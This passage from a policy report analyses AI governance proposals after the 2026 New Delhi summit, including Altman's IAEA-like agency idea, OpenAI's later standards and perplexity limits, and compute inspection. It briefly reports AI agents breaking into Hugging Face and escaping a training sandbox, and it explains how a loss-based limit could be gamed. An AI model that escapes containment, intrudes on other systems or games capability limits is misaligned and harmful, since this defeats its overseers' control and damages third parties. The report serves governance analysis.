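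The promise about languages could be useful for safety as well as for access. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may grant it in a language that its developer tested less thoroughly, so wider testing could reveal some of these gaps. That was not the stated purpose, however, which was to make AI work better for diverse populations. This promise has at least had some effect outside the summit. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, a questionnaire in which developers describe their safety practices, has a box for multilingual testing that cites it. (The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries.)

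Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, told Nolan it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and he hoped they would start a process leading to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, said that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that these risks were missing from the official outcome. Brakel's account fits the documents better. A process moving towards binding agreements would be expected to build on the promises from Seoul, but Perrigo found no overt mention in the new commitments of the earlier summits' attempts to coordinate on risk.

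Neither the declaration nor the commitments mention an international agency. OpenAI signed the commitments, which would give such an agency nothing to enforce. The next large meeting where anyone could raise Altman's suggestion with governments was the UN's Global Dialogue in July, which Kratsios had just criticised by name.

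## How did other AI company heads, researchers and commentators respond?

Hardly anyone outside government responded to Altman's proposal for an agency either. IAPS gave the fullest direct response, a short passage describing the proposal as the most notable call for international cooperation at the New Delhi summit but saying it was unclear how such a body would work. A few other commentators discussed his warning about superintelligence but not the agency. Brookings' review of the summit, published three weeks after the speech, does not mention the proposal.

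Other people at the summit said a lot about regulation, mostly before Altman spoke or in answer to different questions. They were not replying to him, but they raised most of the arguments that anyone proposing an agency would have to address.

### Pichai, Amodei and Hassabis in New Delhi

Sundar Pichai and Dario Amodei both spoke before Altman on 19 February, so they could not have been responding to his speech. Pichai (2026), in *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI*, said that governments had a vital role as regulators, "setting important rules of the road and addressing key risks". He did not say whether the rules should be national or international, although in 2023 he had expected AI to need treaties eventually.

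Amodei was more specific about the dangers. In Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026), he lists the autonomous behaviour of AI models, their misuse by individuals and governments, and job losses. He wanted Anthropic to work with India to test models for safety and security risks, as national AI security institutes already do elsewhere. Such an arrangement needs no treaty, but the company can end it at any time.

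Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not mention an international agency, though he has often asked for regulation. According to Fortune, he said in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and people making the decisions about AI. In June 2025 he criticised a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. A month earlier, Altman had told Senator Cruz that a single federal approach sounded great.

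Demis Hassabis had a chance to respond, since his slot began half an hour after Altman's ended. According to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026), he called for scientific study of what AI systems can do, with "good guardrails and monitoring systems". He considered international summits critical for encouraging dialogue and cooperation but didn't propose a permanent body.

Hassabis told the BBC that the industry wanted "smart regulation" for "the real risks", meaning misuse by bad actors and loss of control over more powerful systems. Asked whether he could slow progress down to give experts more time, he replied that his company was "only one player in the ecosystem". That is a good argument for coordination, because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a competitor. He also said that keeping up with AI was "the hard thing" for regulators, which is presumably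 why Altman wanted the proposed agency to respond rapidly.

Hassabis had himself argued for an international institution and given the IAEA as an example. He was answering an interviewer who asked whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). He may have left the idea out in New Delhi because he doubted that governments would agree. A year earlier, in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he had said that AI rules only work when most nations accept them, and that this seemed "very difficult for the world to do". He compared the problem to climate change. By June 2025 he was still calling for more cooperation but found it "difficult" in "today's geopolitical context", as Geo News' *International agreement on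 AI ‘hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief* (2025) reports.

All four men attended a round table with Modi on the afternoon of the speech, along with about two dozen other executives. Digital Watch's long summary of the session is mostly about investments in India and does not mention an agency. Altman spoke about democratization there. The closest thing to a disagreement over central control was between two other executives. Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, said at the summit that everyone who runs AI "should have access to the on and off button", as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported. Nikesh Arora of the security company Palo Alto Networks wanted kill switches to stop AI systems that go rogue. A switch can serve both purposes, but somebody has to decide who may use it. If only the user controls it, as Mensch would prefer, an international agency could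 ask for a dangerous system to be turned off but could not enforce the request.

The most widely shared image of the summit showed Altman and Amodei declining to hold hands in a group photograph. Zvi, in his weekly AI newsletter *AI 157 Burn the Boats*, took it as a sign of how little the companies cooperate. A photograph is poor evidence of that, and in September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both urged governments at the UN to cooperate on AI safety standards, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026).

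### The national agencies that rivals proposed later

Five months after the summit, Hassabis proposed an American watchdog. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street firms under the supervision of a government commission.

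The AI version would start with voluntary tests. Developers would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release, and the body would check them for dangerous cyber, biological and "deception" capabilities. Once the tests proved reliable, the government could require models to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. Its rules would cover every frontier model, regardless of where it was made or whether it was openly released.

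This avoids the problem that had worried Hassabis in 2025, because the US government could set up the body alone, and foreign developers who wanted American customers would have to accept its tests. But a developer who gives a model away has much less to lose by ignoring them. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber capabilities and pose even graver biological and nuclear threats. His plan would do little to control those models if they came from abroad.

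The American government had also become more interested in regulation by then. In June 2026 it froze Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call" and said he was hearing "very positive" things from the administration about his plan. The White House could support the plan without reversing its position in New Delhi, where Kratsios had rejected global governance but not every form of national oversight.

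Axios reports that Amodei also wanted a national regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees American air safety, and wanted it to have the power to block unsafe models. Both plans are much more specific than Altman's sentence about the IAEA. They are also easier to start, because each needs only one government, but neither would give China or anyone else a reason to trust American inspectors' findings.

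### Russell and Bengio

On 18 February, the day before Altman's speech, Stuart Russell told NDTV that nearly all the leading AI chief executives admitted there was an enormous risk to humanity, and that in private they would say "I wish I could stop" (*Sam Altman, At Delhi Summit, Shares One Thing He Agrees With Others*, 2026). He said one had told him that the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because it would get governments to regulate. Russell did not name this executive, so others cannot check the account. He appealed to governments to act early.

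Nuclear history partly supports his appeal. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, almost three decades before the Chernobyl accident but after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

NDTV presented Russell's warning alongside Altman's speech and reported a consensus at the summit in favour of regulating AI. Any consensus was loose, because Russell wanted governments to prevent a catastrophe and Kratsios wanted no global rules.

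Yoshua Bengio was in New Delhi to present the International AI Safety Report, which he and a panel of experts had finished before the summit. It reviews the scientific evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Brookings highlighted its discussion of dangerous-capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises to take certain precautions if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. An agency could check whether a company had kept such a promise, but it would first need good tests, and the existing ones are immature, according to the report. Bengio had endorsed international governance in 2023, but presenting the report was not an endorsement of Altman's agency.

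### A good idea without a sponsor

IAPS had doubts about an IAEA for AI because the United States had explicitly rejected global governance and UN agencies might be too slow to keep up with the technology.

The second reason is weaker than it looks, because Altman did not ask for a UN agency. A new body could be as independent of the UN as the IAEA is, though that independence did not make the IAEA respond quickly to Iran. The American objection is much more serious, since most of the companies the new body would need to coordinate are American.

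IAPS saw some role for smaller countries that are good at building consensus. Singapore was due to host a scientific meeting on priorities for AI safety research, and Switzerland will hold the next summit. Either country could host negotiations, but they cannot provide access to the companies that an agency would need to deal with.

Wroe (2026) and Zvi both responded to Altman's speech, but neither argued for or against an agency. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Warns the World Is Unprepared for Superintelligence*, in the Australian Financial Review, Wroe focused more on Altman's forecast than on his proposal. Wroe called his the "standout speech" of the summit and wondered whether any of the leaders in the room had asked themselves, "What if he's right?" Zvi relayed a similar verdict, that Altman told everyone they weren't ready "and got ignored".

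*India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, Transformer's preview of the summit, reported that few people expected tangible progress on governance. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI policy group, suggested a more modest test of success. She told AFP that governance usually begins with agreement on "what risks matter, what thresholds are unacceptable" (Forster, 2026). She was talking about the summit as a whole, but by her standard Altman's 2026 call was a step back from OpenAI's 2023 proposal, which had named both a risk and a threshold.

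### The wrong model

AI Frontiers made the most detailed case against a nuclear model in June 2025, eight months before the speech, in response to earlier remarks by Hassabis, Altman and others. It argued that the nuclear system works as an export cartel whose members control materials that nobody else can easily get, and that AI has no equivalent. Whether advanced chips could take the place of uranium is partly a technical question. AI Frontiers also pointed out that even one old atomic bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes useful by degrees, so a country with a slightly worse model still has most of the benefits and many of the dangers.

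It preferred bodies that set standards for widely used technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. That is fairly close to what Altman described in New Delhi. A body for "international coordination" without inspectors could resemble the aviation organisation more than the IAEA, so this criticism applies better to the authority OpenAI proposed in 2023.

Some critics also say that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses, and that AI does not. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* disputes that the nuclear line is clear. Most nuclear proliferation crises were arguments about where the line was, and states settled on safeguards they could all accept, even when these were not the most foolproof. Enrichment is an example, since the same plant can make fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb. Governments could negotiate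 a line for AI as well. But this answers only one of the objections, and an AI agency would still have no material to control.

### Harms that are already here

Many campaigners at the summit were concerned about ordinary AI systems. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) cites research on how AI can harm religious and racial minorities, migrants and poor people when officials use it for policing, border control or public services. A coalition of digital rights groups complained that the summit had largely ignored their requests for transparency obligations and independent oversight.

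BOOM's *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit* asked what a woman in Jharkhand, a state in eastern India, can do when a system error erases her from the national record. An agency like the IAEA could not help her. She needs an official in India who can correct the record and an Indian court that can order the correction. These critics could fairly call Altman's proposal a distraction if it took money or political attention away from such remedies, but none of them argued that it does.

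The newsletter article *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* came closer to the distraction argument when it dismissed the first summit's worries, but it did not mention Altman's agency either. Its account of the New Delhi summit was also much more positive than that of BOOM, which wrote that questions about jobs and accountability were raised only in the corridors.

### Who would write the rules?

Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, said that promises from earlier summits had mostly let AI companies "continue to grade their own homework" (Hubenko and Kapoor, 2026, *India kicks off AI Impact Summit amid rising safety concerns*). Kak said this by 16 February, three days before Altman spoke, so the complaint was about voluntary commitments, not his agency. An agency with independent inspectors would be one way to address it, but under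 a body that only coordinated, companies could go on testing their own models and reporting what they chose.

Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, objected that the summit "treats global tech companies as equals to national governments". Krishnan (2026), in *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit*, quotes Gupta as saying that this makes it normal for AI firms to shape the rules directly. Gupta was criticising the summit's design, but the point is also relevant to Altman's suggestion, which left the companies' role open. A nuclear company that dislikes an IAEA Board decision has to lobby a government. If OpenAI had a seat on an AI agency's board, it could help decide which models to inspect, including its own.

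The harshest version of this argument is that companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to get rules that hurt their competitors. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of this in November 2025, after the company reported a large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. According to Fortune, he warned of "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of its regulator, and said the aim was to have open-source models "regulated out of existence".

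LeCun's charge does not fit the New Delhi speech very well, since Altman proposed resilience, not a ban, in response to dangerous open-source models. It is a more serious objection to the plan Hassabis published in July, which would test open models too and rely on the industry's money. The independent board majority Hassabis wanted would help, but the large developers would still be funding an organisation that could keep a free competitor off the American market.

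## What has OpenAI proposed since February 2026?

Altman told the New Delhi summit only that the world "may need" an agency. Over the rest of 2026, he and OpenAI gave more detail but did not settle on one plan. The table shows who would set the rules under each proposal, who would check that developers followed them, and who could tell a developer to stop.

| Proposal (2026) | Who sets the rules | Who checks | Who can say stop |
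| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 June: an international organisation | Nobody named | Nobody named | Unclear; the organisation would make a joint slowdown possible |
| 9 September: national law | Congress | Independent assessors | Each company, until governments agree on shared limits |
| 15 September: an industry standards body | The companies | Probably the body itself | Unclear |
| 21–23 September: global standards | Governments, led by the United States | Governments, by comparing evidence | Each company |
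| 30 November: limits on capability | The companies, by agreement | Nobody named | Each company |

### An organisation that could slow AI down

The proposal closest to the New Delhi speech came in June, in *Built for broad benefit*, a company plan by Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that there "should ultimately be an international organization" to help coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. One goal would be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety research and society's defences could keep up.

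This is firmer than the "may need" in Altman's New Delhi speech. It also gives the organisation a purpose and at least one thing to do in an emergency, both of which the speech lacked. Altman wanted a body that could respond rapidly but did not say what the response might be.

It is still unclear who would order the slowdown. The proposed organisation might have the authority to halt a training run, or it might only be a place where governments and companies arrange a pause. The June plan does not mention the IAEA, inspections, audits or a threshold. Yet a joint slowdown needs some way to check that participants comply, because a company that stopped while its rivals secretly carried on would fall behind. Altman and Pachocki call the incentives of commercial and national competition "hard to escape", but they do not explain how the organisation would overcome them.

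"Ultimately" also fits badly with their forecasts. They expect AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within the next few years, and OpenAI believes that by March 2028, then 21 months away, AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research alongside its staff. If the organisation is meant to slow development when AI starts to speed itself up, it has to exist by about that date.

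OpenAI's first goal in the same plan is to build an automated AI researcher, so the company would be asking the organisation to restrain OpenAI's own main project. Altman and Pachocki argue that alignment is a hard research problem and that people will need AI's help to solve it. That may well be right, but it makes an inspector's job harder, because the same automated researcher could work on making models safer and more capable in a single day.

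In July, Altman suggested an international forum led by the United States. The September proposals relied even more on American leadership.

### The "AI policy window"

Also in July, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and by September it was telling governments that they had little time left to act.

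On 9 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, set out the company's position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do. The rules would include common tests, independent assessments, cybersecurity requirements and incident reports, and would apply only to the few well-funded companies that build the most capable systems. One reporting rule closely fits the Hugging Face case. If a company's model gets past another organisation's security during a test and reaches protected systems or data, the company would have to tell the victim promptly and in writing.

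This is much closer to Altman's 2023 Senate testimony than to his May 2025 testimony, when he wanted a "light touch" framework. It is still weaker than the 2023 request because Lehane did not propose a licence that an official could revoke. OpenAI promised to slow or stop work on systems it could not make safe enough, under its own Preparedness Framework. It also asked governments to agree on "shared safety bars" for when everyone should do so, but until they agree, OpenAI decides for itself when to stop.

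OpenAI also changed its position on state laws. In 2025 Altman had complained about 50 different sets of rules, but Lehane now wanted states to keep legislating until Congress acted, so that similar state laws would add up to a national standard. The company endorsed four California bills that day:

- SB 813, on how the state designates independent organisations to assess AI risks
- AB 1405, on the registration and independence of AI auditors
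- SB 1119, on protections for children who use companion chatbots
- AB 1864, on screening by companies that make synthetic DNA or the equipment for it

Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. The company's *Public policy agenda* also supports three state safety laws, in California, New York and Illinois, partly because they protect whistleblowers and provide "enforceable accountability". SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI opposed in 2024, would also have protected whistleblowers.

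OpenAI's support for these four bills weakens the criticism that it backs distant rules but fights those close to becoming law. The legislature had already passed the bills, so OpenAI's support came too late to affect those votes. It could still have mattered, because the governor had not yet signed them, and OpenAI had lobbied the same governor for a veto in 2024.

Lehane said OpenAI would argue for "compatible international approaches" to measuring capabilities, keeping human control and deciding when development should slow or stop. He did not ask for an international organisation, and governments can have compatible rules without sharing an inspector or admitting each other's inspectors. He thought the United States needed credible domestic standards before it could lead abroad, roughly the order OpenAI had proposed in 2023.

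### A standards body run by the companies

OpenAI wanted to agree on standards with its competitors without waiting for Congress. In the same article, Lehane promised to work with other frontier companies on a voluntary effort "with or without government support", starting with how they monitor their models for unintended behaviour. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

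Other details come from unnamed sources. The Information reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* that the three companies had been talking before Dario Amodei publicly called for coordination on testing and audits that month. It also reported, in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, that they hoped to launch the body in late 2026 or early 2027 without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives the body's reported name and adds that the companies had at first wanted federal oversight.

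The proposed AI body is modeled on FINRA, the Wall Street body that Demis Hassabis had cited as an example in July. FINRA's power comes from the law, which generally requires firms that sell securities to the American public to belong to it. FINRA can fine or expel them. Without government backing, the AI version would have the industry's money and expertise but could not stop a company that disliked its findings from leaving.

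Lehane wrote that industry standards should add to mandatory rules, not replace them. In the same article, he complained that frontier companies "largely set their own rules" and wanted democratically accountable standards instead. A body that three of those companies design would make their rules more uniform, which might help a future regulator, but the companies would still be setting their own rules.

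OpenAI also supports the Appia Foundation, apparently a separate effort. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the foundation works to make safety practices fit together across organisations, countries and the supply chain.

### Global standards led by the United States

On 21 September, OpenAI turned to international coordination with *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. The paper mainly asks for a "mechanism that facilitates complementary national and international frontier standards", and for common measurements and incident-reporting procedures so that countries can act together. OpenAI wanted the United States to take the lead.

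Gizmodo's *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, Washington would act through existing organisations, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and work with other countries on technical standards that also cover recursive self-improvement. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. When Altman testified in 2025, he did not think the institute's help with AI standards was necessary.

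The authority that OpenAI proposed in 2023 could have inspected systems, required audits and restricted deployment. A standard is an agreed way of doing something, such as testing whether a model can help make a pathogen, and carries none of these powers by itself. Developers can legally ignore it unless a government has written it into law. A licensing requirement, which Altman asked the Senate for in 2023, would require developers to get official approval before going ahead.

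Standards could nonetheless make inspections possible later. Nuclear inspectors can do their work because states agree on how to weigh and count uranium, and AI has no equivalent yet. If two countries test for the same dangerous ability in different ways, neither can learn much from the other's results. OpenAI may therefore have proposed the step that has to come first. However, it did not present the standards as a step towards an inspectorate, and a mechanism that "facilitates" standards has much less power than an authority that enforces them.

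Curi (2026) reported in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways* that OpenAI published its standards during talks between the United States and China. Several industry leaders had already called for a coordinated slowdown, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026). Gizmodo asked whether Beijing would be happy to let the United States define global standards. The word "complementary" leaves room for China to write its own standards, but someone would then have to decide whether the two sets matched.

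### Altman at the Security Council

Altman addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September, at a meeting convened by France. According to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Altman spoke after Yoshua Bengio and largely agreed with him, but saw two main dangers rather than Bengio's three. Altman's two were that people might lose control of the future to AI and that AI might concentrate power in too few hands.

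He told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. Taken literally, this would end frontier development, because nobody can show that the risk is zero. His practical test was less strict, requiring companies to make a strong case that a model will stay under human control before they train it. He didn't say who would judge the case. In aviation or medicine an official does, and a company that judges its own case has an interest in finding it strong.

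Altman wanted common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight. These would let countries compare evidence and, in Stanciuc's words, "verify compliance". That goes a little beyond the text of two days earlier, because comparing results can verify compliance only if someone checks that the results are true. He also asked for rapid incident reporting and secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts.

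The reporting system is the part of these proposals closest to the rapid response Altman "especially" wanted in New Delhi. If a model broke into a hospital network in one country, other countries could be alerted and protect their own hospitals within hours, without waiting for a vote. But the system would only share information, and would not give anyone the power to switch off the model.

As for stopping, Altman said that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do it again. Constantin reported that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models that month, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox (an enclosed environment meant to keep it away from other systems). Altman also said that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone if AI was to be democratic. The two remarks are compatible, but OpenAI decided on the pause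 alone, and it was the sort of decision he meant.

According to Stanciuc's report of the speech, Altman asked the Security Council for standards and channels rather than an agency modeled on the IAEA. The Council would have been a fitting audience for proposing such an agency, since the IAEA refers its most serious cases there.

### What he reportedly told the staff

In October, Altman privately told employees about three proposals that the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, which relies on unnamed sources. The proposals were a regulator like the IAEA, a merger of the leading labs, and a scenario in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", presumably by using a superintelligence to destroy or disable its rivals' chips. Altman reportedly leaned towards the regulator. The Chinese outlet Huxiu, which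 summarised the article, also reported his view that OpenAI could not willingly give up its competitive advantage in the meantime.

The preference is plausible, because Altman had spent the year warning against the concentration of AI in one company or country. A single firm would concentrate it the most, and a merger would come close, although OpenAI had suggested in 2023 that governments might set up a joint project for the industry. Of the three, only a regulator would leave several developers in existence.

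His reported view about competition is harder to reconcile with his earlier statement at the Security Council that being in a race was no excuse for rash decisions. A company can believe this and still refuse to fall behind, since it would rather have rules that bind everyone than slow down alone. But if every developer reasons this way, they will all keep racing until the agency exists, and they may reach superintelligence first. However, OpenAI's September pause, which the company later wrote came "at a real competitive cost", shows that it will sometimes accept a delay.

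### Limits on superintelligence

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, a short OpenAI text that returned to one of the ideas in their 2023 proposal. They argued that AI should give people more power over their lives, and that this was a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build a superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its own future, and that every frontier company should be willing to make the same commitment.

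Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes the two principles they proposed. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Constantin reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

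OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested that the most advanced efforts might at some point limit the growth of the compute they use for new models. Later, in 2023, OpenAI suggested that developers might agree to limit how much the capability of the best models grows each year. A yearly limit lets developers move on each year whether or not they understand what they have built, while the 2026 proposal would make them wait until they do, however long that takes. The new rule is better if somebody can tell when a developer has reached that understanding.

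In 2023, the IAEA-like authority was supposed to back the limit, but the 2026 text names no such authority. Constantin notes that the text also does not specify the first limit, who would check companies' compliance, or what would happen if a company did not comply. Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they did not propose a way to decide.

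Downes exaggerated in calling the principles a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, because a limit that can rise still stops a company that fails the test. But the criticism is close to right if the company itself decides whether it has passed.

The one possible enforcer is the US government. OpenAI had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House with Google, Meta and other companies, and Altman said that a discussion about limits could help the signatories keep their promise to set standards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the accord includes internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards, and that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Even if it did, the government would have authority only over US companies.

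### Perplexity as a yardstick

The 2023 proposal did not include a unit for measuring a limit. This time OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki had argued for this measure a few days earlier and published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5. Altman called this the most important thing the company had published in a while and hoped the field would agree on "common limits".

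A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a text is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and a perplexity of 4. This is the same uncertainty as a choice between four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum allowed perplexity.

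The measure has two advantages. A developer can calculate it before the model has learned to do anything useful or dangerous, and it changes when training methods improve, which a limit on compute would miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment making the second point by an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Greater efficiency seems to account for a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

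Mowshowitz also sees two obvious problems. One is that scores from different companies are hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 2,400, but one company's software splits the page into 1,200 tokens and the other's into 1,500. The losses per token are then 2.0 and 1.6, and the perplexities about 7.4 and 5.0, although neither model is better. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but not the effect of training on different data, which can make a model good at one sort of text and poor at another.

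The other, more serious problem for a limit is that perplexity describes a model after pretraining, when it has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to reason through problems and carry out tasks. By Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's figures, pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have let OpenAI make nearly all of that progress. The figures are imperfect evidence, since OpenAI tested on a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens. Pretraining has begun to improve quickly again since GPT-5.2, so a limit would constrain progress more today than it would have in 2023.

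Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining. The study compared reasoning models that anyone can download, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose about half as fast as they did for the best open models overall (52%, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%). A cap would therefore at most halve the speed of progress. It could easily slow progress by less than that, because companies that could no longer improve their pretraining would put all their effort into other methods. Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over to the leading companies.

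Perplexity also doesn't compare models with people, though OpenAI wants limits "relative to people". Someone would have to work out which score means that a system is, for example, twice as good as the best human scientists. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. Unless that changes, a limit on perplexity can slow developers down, but they won't know from it how far ahead of people their next model will be.

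### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He thanked OpenAI for the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He understood OpenAI's plan to mean that each company would individually adopt the common limits and promise not to cross one until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

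Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, it is easy to game, and it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. The last two are related, because a company close to the limit could hold some of its best material back from pretraining and teach it to the model afterwards, when nobody was measuring the loss. The model would end up just as capable, but the company would technically have kept its promise to stay within the limit.

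*Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that, on the same day as OpenAI's text, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Anthropic had by then adopted some limits of its own: it postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment, and said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. Unlike OpenAI's proposal, these measures include specific numbers, and outsiders could in principle hold the company to them, although Anthropic can change them whenever it likes.

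The two companies agree on more than they dispute. Both want to avoid recursive self-improvement without human control, and both have now given their competitors information that AI companies rarely share. Other companies and governments still have to take the two loss curves largely on trust, because each company measured raw versions of its own models, which it does not release to the public.

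## Can AI development be inspected the way nuclear material is?

Nuclear inspectors can check a state's figures by weighing the material themselves. Researchers have spent several years looking for something in AI that an inspector could measure, and most have settled on compute. Measuring compute should work reasonably well for large training runs in known data centres. Hidden sites are a much harder problem, as are dangerous abilities that take less compute to produce every year.

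### What nuclear inspectors measure

Uranium and plutonium are suited to inspection because they are difficult to produce in weapons-grade form and inspectors can weigh, sample and seal them. IAEA inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacturing. For plutonium this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235, the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into weapon parts, assuming it had already built and tested the rest of the weapon.

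| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times help determine how often inspectors visit. The agency's traditional goals for detecting a theft or diversion range from about one month for the most dangerous material to one year for low-enriched uranium. Even the shortest goal is longer than the 7 to 10 days in the table, so a well-prepared state could in theory finish its weapon parts before anyone noticed. Critics also dispute the quantities. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues that they should be about eight times smaller.

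A state can take a significant quantity of nuclear material all at once or a little at a time. To hide the loss, it might replace fuel with dummies or borrow material from another plant while inspectors are visiting. Inspectors guard against this by comparing what entered a plant with what left and what remains. But that comparison starts from the state's own declaration, so it cannot reveal a plant the state never declared.

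*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed how well nuclear inspection has worked. The strongest widely used systems have no known major failures, although few states are known to have attempted serious cheating against them. Safeguards from before the Additional Protocol repeatedly missed undeclared sites, and Iraq nearly built a bomb despite them. An AI agency would likewise need to check known data centres and look for others.

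### Compute instead of uranium

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for monitoring compute rather than data, algorithms or finished models. Large training runs need so much equipment and electricity that outsiders can detect them. Governments can restrict who buys advanced chips. And compute comes in countable units.

If someone takes 8 kg of plutonium from a plant, the plant has 8 kg less, but a chip looks the same whether it has spent three months training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather. AI inspectors would therefore have to find the chips and also work out what they had been used for. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues more broadly that nuclear checks rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, while nobody has a comparable way to detect a harmful AI system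 in advance.

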